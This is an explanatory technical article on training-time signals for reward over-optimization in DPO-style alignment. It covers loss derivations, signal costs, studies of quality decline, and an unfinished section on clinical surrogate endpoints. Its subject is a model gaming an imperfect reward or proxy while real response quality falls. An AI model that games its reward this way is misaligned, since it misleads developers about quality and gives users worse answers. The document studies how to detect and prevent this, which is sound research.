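# Which Training-Time Signals Predict Reward Over-Optimization in Direct Alignment?

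## What can be watched during a direct alignment run?

Direct alignment methods train a language model on human preferences without using a separate reward model. A developer takes a model that already writes usable text, collects pairs of responses in which a rater has marked one as better, and trains the model on those pairs. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to write text that scores well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known direct alignment method, DPO. IPO and SLiC are similar methods.

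All of these methods can over-optimize, meaning that past some point the model's own responses get worse while the training statistics keep improving. To stop in time, or to pick the best of several runs, a developer needs a number that is available during training. There are about ten candidates, and most are computed directly from the training objective.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

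A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for win and lose). The responses may come from the model in training or from different models. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets record only one rater's verdict or the majority verdict on each pair. A pair that split raters 60 to 40 therefore looks the same as a unanimous one.

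A language model $\pi$ gives a whole response a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments), each conditional on the text before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}).$$

The product is tiny for any response of normal length, so practitioners work with its natural logarithm.

To get from verdicts to something trainable, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

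$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest reward without moving too far from where it began. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that usually comes from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. The objective is

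$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out the proof. Expand the KL term, divide by $\beta$, and fold the reward into the logarithm. For one prompt the objective becomes

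$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it sums to $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ repairs that and defines

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)+\log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum, zero, only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

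Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, maximize the likelihood of the recorded verdicts, and the DPO loss follows:

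$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward, with $i=w$ for the chosen response and $i=l$ for the rejected one. The reward margin is the difference inside $\sigma$, $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$.

### One form, three losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO belongs to a family of methods that each minimize the average of $g(z)$, where $z$ is the reward margin and $g$ is a convex function that differs between methods. The choice of $g$ determines what happens to a pair that the model already separates well.

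| Method | $g(z)$ | Once the margin is large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | keeps falling toward 0 and never reaches it |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | lowest at $z=1$, rises beyond it |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | exactly 0 from $z=1$ onward |

The original papers define the IPO and SLiC losses slightly differently from the table. Azar and colleagues wrote the IPO loss as the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and $1/(2\tau)$, which matches the table, up to a constant factor, when $\beta=2\tau$. The SLiC loss in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) differs more. It applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities, with no reference model in the formula, and adds a fine-tuning term to keep the model near its starting point. Experiments on over-optimization generally use the table's version, so their SLiC results may not apply to the original method.

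How to interpret a margin depends on the shape of $g$. Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one of which always wins. The DPO optimum gives the loser zero probability for any $\beta$, so the margin is infinite. With $\tau=1$ and an even initial split, the IPO optimum gives the winner a probability of 62%. A pair with only one recorded verdict enters the loss as if the winner always won, even though real preferences are seldom that one-sided.

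### The signals and what they cost

Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ stand for the change in log-probability since the start, $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for the chosen and the rejected response.

| Signal | Formula | Text it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | $\beta(a_w-a_l)$ | fixed pairs | none on training batches |
| Reward accuracy | share of pairs with $a_w>a_l$ | fixed pairs | none on training batches |
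| Ranking accuracy | share with $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ | fixed pairs | none on training batches |
| Validation loss | mean of $g(\beta(a_w-a_l))$ on held-out pairs | fixed pairs | one scoring pass |
| Chosen likelihood, absolute | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | fixed responses | none on training batches |
| Chosen likelihood, relative | $a_w$ | fixed responses | none on training batches |
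| Chosen likelihood, per token | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ divided by length | fixed responses | none on training batches |
| Forward KL | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\log\pi_\theta]$ | reference model's samples | one round of generation, then scoring |
| Reverse KL | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ | trained model's fresh samples | generation at every checkpoint, scoring by both models |
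| Win rate | share of prompts on which a judge prefers $y\sim\pi_\theta$ to a comparison response | trained model's fresh samples | generation at every checkpoint, plus a judge |

Some signals need no extra model passes during training because the loss already requires all four log-probabilities. Computing them on held-out pairs takes one scoring pass, though the reference model has to score those pairs only once. Signals that require generation are slower because the model must produce each response token by token before it can be scored.

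If the developer fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble the model's own samples, so the average of $-a_w$ approximates the forward KL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use this to argue that some fall in chosen likelihood is expected when the policy moves away from the reference. The approximation should be poor when the chosen responses came from other sources, as in UltraFeedback, a common training set. Its responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

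Win rate is more expensive to measure than the other signals. For each evaluation in the scaling-laws experiments, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared two responses of up to 512 tokens, shown in random order, on each of 256 held-out prompts. Three losses, seven values of $\beta$ and three model sizes make 63 runs, so evaluating five checkpoints per run requires roughly 80,000 comparisons. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small changes between neighboring checkpoints mean little. Human judges cost far more, which is why most studies use a model. In the original DPO paper's summarization test, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% of the comparisons involving DPO, and the humans agreed with one another on 65%.

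### One pair in numbers

Take a chosen response of 25 tokens and a rejected one of 20, with $\beta=0.1$. The figures are invented, but the pattern is common.

| | Start | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −50 | −52 | −60 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −44 | −50 | −74 |
| Chosen, per token | −2.00 | −2.08 | −2.40 |
| $a_w$ | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| $a_l$ | 0 | −6 | −30 |
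| Reward margin | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| IPO loss | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| SLiC loss | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Correct by reward accuracy | no | yes | yes |
| Correct by ranking accuracy | no | no | yes |

The margin rises from 0 to 2 even though the chosen response becomes about 22,000 times less likely ($e^{10}$). This can happen because the loss depends only on $a_w-a_l$, so it improves whenever the rejected response's log-probability falls faster than the chosen one's.

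Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. They produced it in a very simple setting, using DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01.

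The two accuracies differ at checkpoint A. The model has moved toward the chosen response relative to the reference, so the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy, but the model is still more likely to produce the rejected response. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical of the two, because users get samples from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference. However, ranking accuracy is affected by length, because longer responses have lower probabilities. In the example, the chosen response has the higher log-probability per token from the start (−2.0 against −2.2). For a real model, Zephyr-7B-DPO, Chen and colleagues measured 42% ranking accuracy on the AlpacaFarm validation set, and 54% after dividing log-probabilities by length.

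Cases like checkpoint A show that the DPO loss can fall while the model still favors the rejected response. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF share an objective if and only if the RLHF optimum ranks every chosen response above the rejected one. That conclusion is too strong, because the derivation above doesn't depend on which response the RLHF optimum ranks higher, and Azar and colleagues prove that the two optima coincide whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimizer.

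Such a ranking can be optimal under the objective. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the chosen response in the example. By a formula that Chen and colleagues derive, the exact optimum adds $\log(0.6/0.4)/\beta\approx 4.05$ to the reference model's log-probability gap of −6. The gap is then about −1.95, so the rejected response is still more likely, and the margin is 0.405. Checkpoint A is almost exactly at this optimum, while checkpoint B has overshot it, with a margin that implies 88% of raters prefer the chosen response. The DPO loss is still much lower at B because the dataset recorded a single verdict rather than the 60% preference rate.

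### Fixed responses and fresh samples

When a chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it, and a statistic computed only on the preference pair doesn't show which ones. Chosen likelihood collapsed in both the Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1B cases. In the Llama-3-8B case, the probability went mostly to harmless variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case. In the OLMo-1B case, some of it went to "Yes", the opposite of the trained answer.

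Dataset-based and sample-based signals can differ systematically, not just because of noise. Tang and colleagues compared reverse KL with the average squared log-ratio difference on dataset responses, which direct alignment losses restrain near the start of training. The two have gradients of the same form, but reverse KL uses responses from the current model and the squared difference uses responses from the dataset. In a toy example with Gaussian mixtures, the dataset-based quantity had low points far from the reference model, so reducing it did not reliably bring the model back. In summarization runs, the two moved together when $\beta$ was large, but the link weakened when $\beta$ was small and the model moved far from the reference, which is when a developer most needs to know the true distance.

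Fresh samples alone are not enough to detect over-optimization. Reverse KL uses them but does not measure their quality, so it can have the same value for a model that has moved far toward better answers as for one that has moved toward worse ones. Win rate is the only signal in the table that measures the quality of the model's own text, though a model judge only approximates the judgment of the people who will read the responses.

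### When to stop, and which run to keep

A developer may want a signal to help decide when to stop a single run, by showing whether quality has peaked so far, or to help choose among runs that differ in $\beta$, learning rate, loss or data, by predicting which will end with the best model. A signal that works for one purpose may not work for the other.

Zhao and colleagues had to decide when to stop training when they applied SLiC directly to human feedback data. The hinge part of the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. They used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to choose a checkpoint, and the same model ranked that checkpoint's summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time. That figure is probably inflated because the same model did both the selection and the scoring. Still, the example shows that a sample-based signal can help choose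 a checkpoint when the loss cannot.

A signal that rises throughout training is of little use on its own for deciding when to stop, because it has no turning point to show when quality peaks. DPO's margin tends to rise this way, and KL rose almost monotonically in the scaling-laws experiments. To stop on such a signal, the developer needs a threshold from earlier runs. Some signals are also hard to use for choosing among runs, because their scale depends on $\beta$ or the loss function. A margin of 2.0 means a log-ratio difference of 20 at $\beta=0.1$ and of 200 at $\beta=0.01$, and a DPO validation loss cannot be compared with an IPO one at all. Accuracies, KL and win rates keep their meaning when $\beta$ or the loss function changes.

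Studies do not always separate deciding when to stop a run from choosing among runs. The scaling-laws paper plots final win rates across settings separately from win rates at checkpoints within a run. Tang and colleagues pool checkpoints from all values of $\beta$ and all stages of training in one plot of KL against win rate, then split the DPO results by $\beta$ in another. A pooled curve can look smooth even if the relationship within any single run is weak, and someone deciding when to stop needs the relationship within their own run. Someone choosing among runs can train them all and compare the finished models. To avoid the expense of training them all, they would need a signal that forecasts the final ranking from an early checkpoint, which is a harder test than describing models that already exist.

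## Why does response quality decline as training continues?

Over-optimization is easiest to see in RLHF. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model can learn to score well on it without writing better text. Measuring the gap between score and quality takes many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

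The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and milder declines. The same pattern appeared with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, so selecting hard enough on an imperfect score can cause the decline by itself, without training damaging the network.

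Direct alignment has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the same decline would appear there.

### The decline in direct alignment

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this decline in their 2024 experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on the summarization data, they trained it for one pass (epoch) through 92,000 preference pairs. The 63 runs covered DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ for each model size. The learning rate and batch size stayed the same throughout, and a full run took about 720 updates. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of the epoch.

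For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. In the runs with a small $\beta$, which let the model move far from the reference, the win rate was highest after about 25% of the data and then fell while KL kept growing. The checkpoints were far apart, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. At the measured peak, the models had trained for only about 30 updates since the learning rate finished warming up to its full value.

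DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO models stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, and their response quality declined less, probably because only IPO's loss reduces the margin when it overshoots the target. SLiC's loss stops increasing the margin at a finite value, but this doesn't seem to be enough, since SLiC did no better than DPO.

Model size also affected the decline. The 1B model had the lowest win rates, moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Small models may depend more on simple features of the data, such as length. When the researchers regressed the log-ratio of each model's own summaries on their length, length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the larger ones. But length doesn't fully explain the decline, because the 2.8B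 model still over-optimized after they added a length correction to the loss. A smaller check with Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, showed a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC.

### Newer and larger models

More recent models show the same hump. Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with $\beta=0.1$, updating only small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). They measured win rates against the starting model on 805 prompts, judged by Llama-3-70B. For every base model tested, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

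A single epoch of DPO can leave a model worse than its starting checkpoint. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 preference pairs, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. They rated the results in Elo points, where the gap between two ratings determines the expected share of wins. At 4B, the best setting gained 176 points over the starting checkpoint and finished about 295 points above the worst. The worst setting therefore ended roughly 120 points below the checkpoint and would lose about two in three comparisons with it. These are final scores, so they don't show whether that run peaked midway or was bad from the beginning, and each setting had only one training run.

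The Qwen3 results complicate two lessons from Pythia, that larger models are safer and that a small $\beta$ is dangerous. Rafailov and colleagues used a single learning rate for all sizes, but in the Qwen3 runs the best learning rate for chat quality rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell through 14B, so a larger model may need a lower learning rate. The best setting for chat quality at 4B, 8B and 14B combined a low learning rate with $\beta=0.01$, the loosest constraint in the grid.

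The value of $\beta$ doesn't determine how far a model moves. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models training on a pair as stopping once the gradient with respect to the log-ratio difference falls below a small threshold $\tau$. That gradient starts at $\beta/2$, so if $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the model hardly moves, even though the constraint is nominally very loose.

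The timing of the peak varies just as much. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated their grid on UltraFeedback, the setting with the best overall score at every model size used the highest learning rate they tested. That would make sense if a single epoch usually ended before the peak, and it agrees with Barla and colleagues, who saw improvement over the first few epochs on the same dataset. But the loosely constrained Pythia runs peaked within about a quarter of an epoch, so a developer can't find the peak by counting epochs.

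### Many solutions with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference pairs constraining only a tiny part of what the model can do. Their example has one prompt and three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The dataset contains two comparisons, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$, and neither includes $y_3$.

Suppose the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, and let $z$ be the reward margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The DPO loss, summed over the two verdicts, is

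$$-\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z).$$

The loss is lowest when the margin $z$ is $0$, where it equals $2\log 2\approx 1.39$. The margin is zero whenever the trained model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, whatever that probability is. The policies $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $(0.01,\,0.01,\,0.98)$ therefore both minimize the loss. In the limit, so does $(0,\,0,\,1)$, a model that never produces either response that raters saw.

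Translating these policies back into rewards shows how little it takes to end up with the bad one. If the reference is uniform, the policy $(p,\,p,\,1-2p)$ is exactly optimal for a reward that puts $y_3$ ahead of the other two by

$$\beta\log\frac{1-2p}{p}.$$

For $p=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gap is 0.46, which assumes that 61% of raters would prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. At $\beta=0.01$, the gap is 0.046 and the assumed share is 51%. The data can't rule out either assumption. When $\beta$ is smaller, a smaller error about an unseen response can shift nearly all the probability onto it. This fits the early decline of the loosely constrained Pythia runs.

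More comparisons would fix this example. If three raters in four preferred $y_1$ to $y_3$, then with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, the loss would have a single minimum at $(3/7,\,3/7,\,1/7)$. This can't be done for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ possible 50-token responses to each prompt, and the Reddit dataset had only 92,000 comparisons in total.

In general, we can treat $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a vector with an entry for every prompt and response. Each comparison is a row with $+1$ at the chosen response, $-1$ at the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. The loss depends on the vector only through its products with these rows, so a change whose product with every row is zero does not affect the loss. For example, lowering the log-probability of every compared response to a prompt by the same amount changes no margin. The probabilities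 must still sum to 1, so the unseen responses gain the probability that the compared ones lose.

Rafailov and colleagues present the existence of such a change as the harder condition in their proof, one that conflicting verdicts can satisfy. But the equal shift works for any set of pairs, so the problem is more general than they suggest. Conflicting verdicts add a finite minimum for DPO.

All this shows only that bad solutions exist. To test whether training finds them, the researchers modeled text generation as a tree with 27 paths, each consisting of three choices among three actions. They trained a small recurrent network on three of the paths and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of them. All three losses moved a substantial amount of probability onto a few paths outside the data, and the paths in the preference pair could lose much of their probability.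 The pattern was similar for $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs spread the probability differently, which is expected if many solutions have the same loss.

The toy experiment tracks how probability shifts among responses but doesn't measure their quality, and its single preference pair is a deliberately extreme case. Unseen responses aren't necessarily worse, as the harmless variants of "Yes" in the Llama-3-8B case showed. A real network also shares its weights across responses, so a change to one pair affects similar text that no rater has seen, sometimes for the better. This is presumably why quality improves at all before it declines. The many-minima argument explains why quality can decline, but it doesn't predict when the decline will start.

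### Why the loss doesn't hold the model back

The squared log-ratio term that Tang and colleagues studied acts like a KL penalty near the start of training, but not once the model has moved away from the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient of the squared term with that of a real KL penalty on a problem with four responses and known rewards. At high $\beta$, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. As $\beta$ fell, their agreement dropped quickly and could even turn negative, in which case the squared term increases the divergence it is meant to limit.

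Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the trained model's probability of the two responses relative to the reference model's, so pairs that the model has become unlikely to produce count for less. This reduced over-optimization, especially when regularization was weak, which is some evidence that they found a real cause.

A related explanation is that the loss flattens as the margin grows. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this explanation to the paper that introduced TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model during training. The curvature of the DPO loss is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.1 at a margin of 2 and less than 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already separates well have almost no effect on training. But IPO's curvature is the same at every margin, and Rafailov and colleagues saw over-optimization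 with IPO as well, so flattening may worsen the decline in DPO but can't fully explain it.

Barla and colleagues express the problem of unseen responses as one of coverage. For a single prompt, they measure how well the dataset covers a policy $\pi$ by

$$\sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses come from, and a low value means good coverage. In one of their tests, a dataset draws three responses with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, and the second response is the best. For a policy that always picks the best response, the sum is about 1.1. For the worst-covered policy it is about 33. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy, because DPO trusts its estimate for a rare response as much as its estimate for a common one.

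The proposed ensemble method needs training data with good coverage only of the policy it is compared against. It trains several models on separate parts of the data and, at each token, uses the lowest probability that any of them gives. A response that one model overrates by accident then gets little weight unless the others overrate it too. With enough models in the ensemble, the win rate rose and then leveled off instead of falling. The proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments.

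Some researchers think the decline is ordinary overfitting. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) takes this view because DPO never uses a reward model to score newly generated responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly attributes overfitting to training data that is too narrow, and over-optimization to using an external signal too much. Overfitting may well contribute to a decline after several epochs, as in the runs by Barla and colleagues, but it is a poor explanation for the Pythia results, where the decline began before the end of the first epoch.

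Better coverage wouldn't remove every cause of the decline. According to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate, even when the model trains only on its own fresh responses. DPO and a win-rate objective can rank models that fall short of the optimum differently, even when both have the same optimum.

### When quality need not decline

An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to worse responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same amount for every output. This proxy ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so choosing the output with the highest proxy score can't systematically lower quality.

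The same holds for any error that preserves the ranking. Take the exact RLHF optimum for a fixed proxy reward $\tilde r$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, and let $R$ be the true quality. Differentiating the average quality for one prompt gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(R,\tilde r).$$

If the proxy ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, their covariance can't be negative, and loosening the constraint never lowers quality. Quality falls only when, among the responses the model currently produces, those with higher proxy scores tend to be worse. This applies only partly to direct alignment, where the implicit reward changes during training.

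Ranking errors don't guarantee a decline, either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true ordering of outputs. A proxy can fail in that way and still be safe to optimize. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The noise puts many individual responses in the wrong order, but the expected gold score still rises steadily with the proxy score, at a rate of

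$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of real improvement. The gold score fell in their experiments, so they concluded that not all of the proxies' errors were of this harmless kind. A decline requires errors that grow, or become more closely tied to high scores, as optimization proceeds.

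Response quality can follow patterns other than a single rise and fall. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selecting among sampled responses, which found conditions under which quality improves steadily, rises and then falls, falls immediately, or falls and then improves. If quality can also recover after a drop in direct alignment, a developer who stops training at the first drop will sometimes stop too early.

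## When can an early measurement stand in for an outcome?

Watching a training statistic instead of judging a model's responses means relying on a substitute, and medicine has a large literature on when that is safe. Finding out whether a treatment helps people live longer or better can take years and thousands of patients. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) cites planning figures for trials of heart attack treatments. A trial that counts deaths needs about 4,000 patients and five years, while one that measures ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, needs about 30 patients and two to four weeks.

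In the second trial, ejection fraction is a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives that should predict the treatment's effect on that outcome. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the last two decades relied on surrogates, mostly without high-level evidence that the surrogate was valid.

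### Prentice's definition and criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gave the first formal definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on it is also a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on the true outcome. Let $Z$ be 1 for patients who get the drug and 0 for patients who get a placebo, and let $S$ be the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. With $f$ for a probability distribution, the definition is

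$$f(S\mid Z)=f(S)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(T\mid Z)=f(T).$$

As written, this covers only whether there is an effect, not its size or direction.

Checking the definition directly would take many trials, and even for a perfect surrogate the two tests would sometimes disagree by chance. Statisticians therefore use four criteria that they can check within one trial. For outcomes on a continuous scale, each criterion is a regression:

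| Criterion | Regression | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $S=\mu_1+d_S Z+\text{error}$ | $d_S\neq 0$ |
| The treatment affects the outcome | $T=\mu_2+d_T Z+\text{error}$ | $d_T\neq 0$ |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | $T=\mu_3+\gamma S+\text{error}$ | $\gamma\neq 0$ |
| The surrogate captures the whole effect | $T=\mu_4+rZ+gS+\text{error}$ | $r=0$ |

The link between the criteria and the definition is easiest to see when $S$ and $T$ are both yes-or-no variables. If the fourth criterion holds, the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate, so

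$$P(T{=}1\mid Z)=P(T{=}1\mid S{=}0)+\big[P(T{=}1\mid S{=}1)-P(T{=}1\mid S{=}0)\big]\,P(S{=}1\mid Z).$$

The third criterion means that the bracket isn't zero. The treatment then changes the outcome exactly when it changes the surrogate, which is Prentice's definition. This can fail when $S$ has more than two possible values, because a drug might raise the surrogate in some patients and lower it in others, so that the effects on the outcome cancel. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, note that the criteria and the definition are equivalent only in the yes-or-no case.

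Here is an invented trial with 16 patients, in which higher scores are better and two patients have each combination of scores.

| Group | $S$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| Placebo | 3 | 5 or 7 |
| Drug | 3 | 5 or 7 |
| Drug | 5 | 9 or 11 |

The drug raises the average surrogate score from 2 to 4, so $d_S=2$, and the average outcome from 4 to 8, so $d_T=4$. Each extra point of $S$ goes with two extra points of $T$, so $\gamma=2$. Patients with a surrogate score of 3 average 6 on the outcome in both groups. Once we know the surrogate score, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome, so $r=0$ and the surrogate meets all four criteria.

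### Why the fourth criterion is hard to establish

In a real trial the estimate of $r$ is never exactly zero, so researchers test whether it differs significantly from zero. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a multiple sclerosis study, counted the criterion as met if the treatment effect became statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate, though it also used three other methods. An effect can also be insignificant just because the trial is small.

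Suppose the drug in the 16-patient trial also changes the outcome by one point through a route that doesn't involve the surrogate. The table gives the estimates for an extra benefit and an extra harm. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate of $r$ at least this far from zero if the true value were zero.

| | No other route | Extra benefit | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_S$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
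| $d_T$ | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| $\gamma$ | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| $r$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| p-value for $r$ | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The surrogate passes in all three cases. With the extra benefit, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about −0.7 to 2.7, so the surrogate could be missing half of the drug's total effect of 5. With four times as many patients and the same pattern of scores, the p-value would drop below 0.01 and the surrogate would fail. A bad surrogate is therefore more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one.

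The second criterion has the opposite problem, because it requires a significant effect on the outcome itself. Buyse and colleagues analyzed two large trials comparing two chemotherapy combinations for advanced ovarian cancer, with time until the disease progressed as the surrogate for survival. The effect on progression was significant (p = 0.013), and the surrogate failed only because the effect on survival was not (p = 0.079). Other statisticians had already pointed out that a trial that shows a significant effect on survival no longer needs a surrogate.

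More patients would solve these problems, but they wouldn't help with common causes. Researchers randomize the treatment, but they can't randomize the surrogate. Patients in better general health may score higher on both $S$ and $T$, even if raising $S$ does nothing for $T$. In Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, there is a formula that makes the bias easy to work out:

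$$r=d_T-g\,d_S,$$

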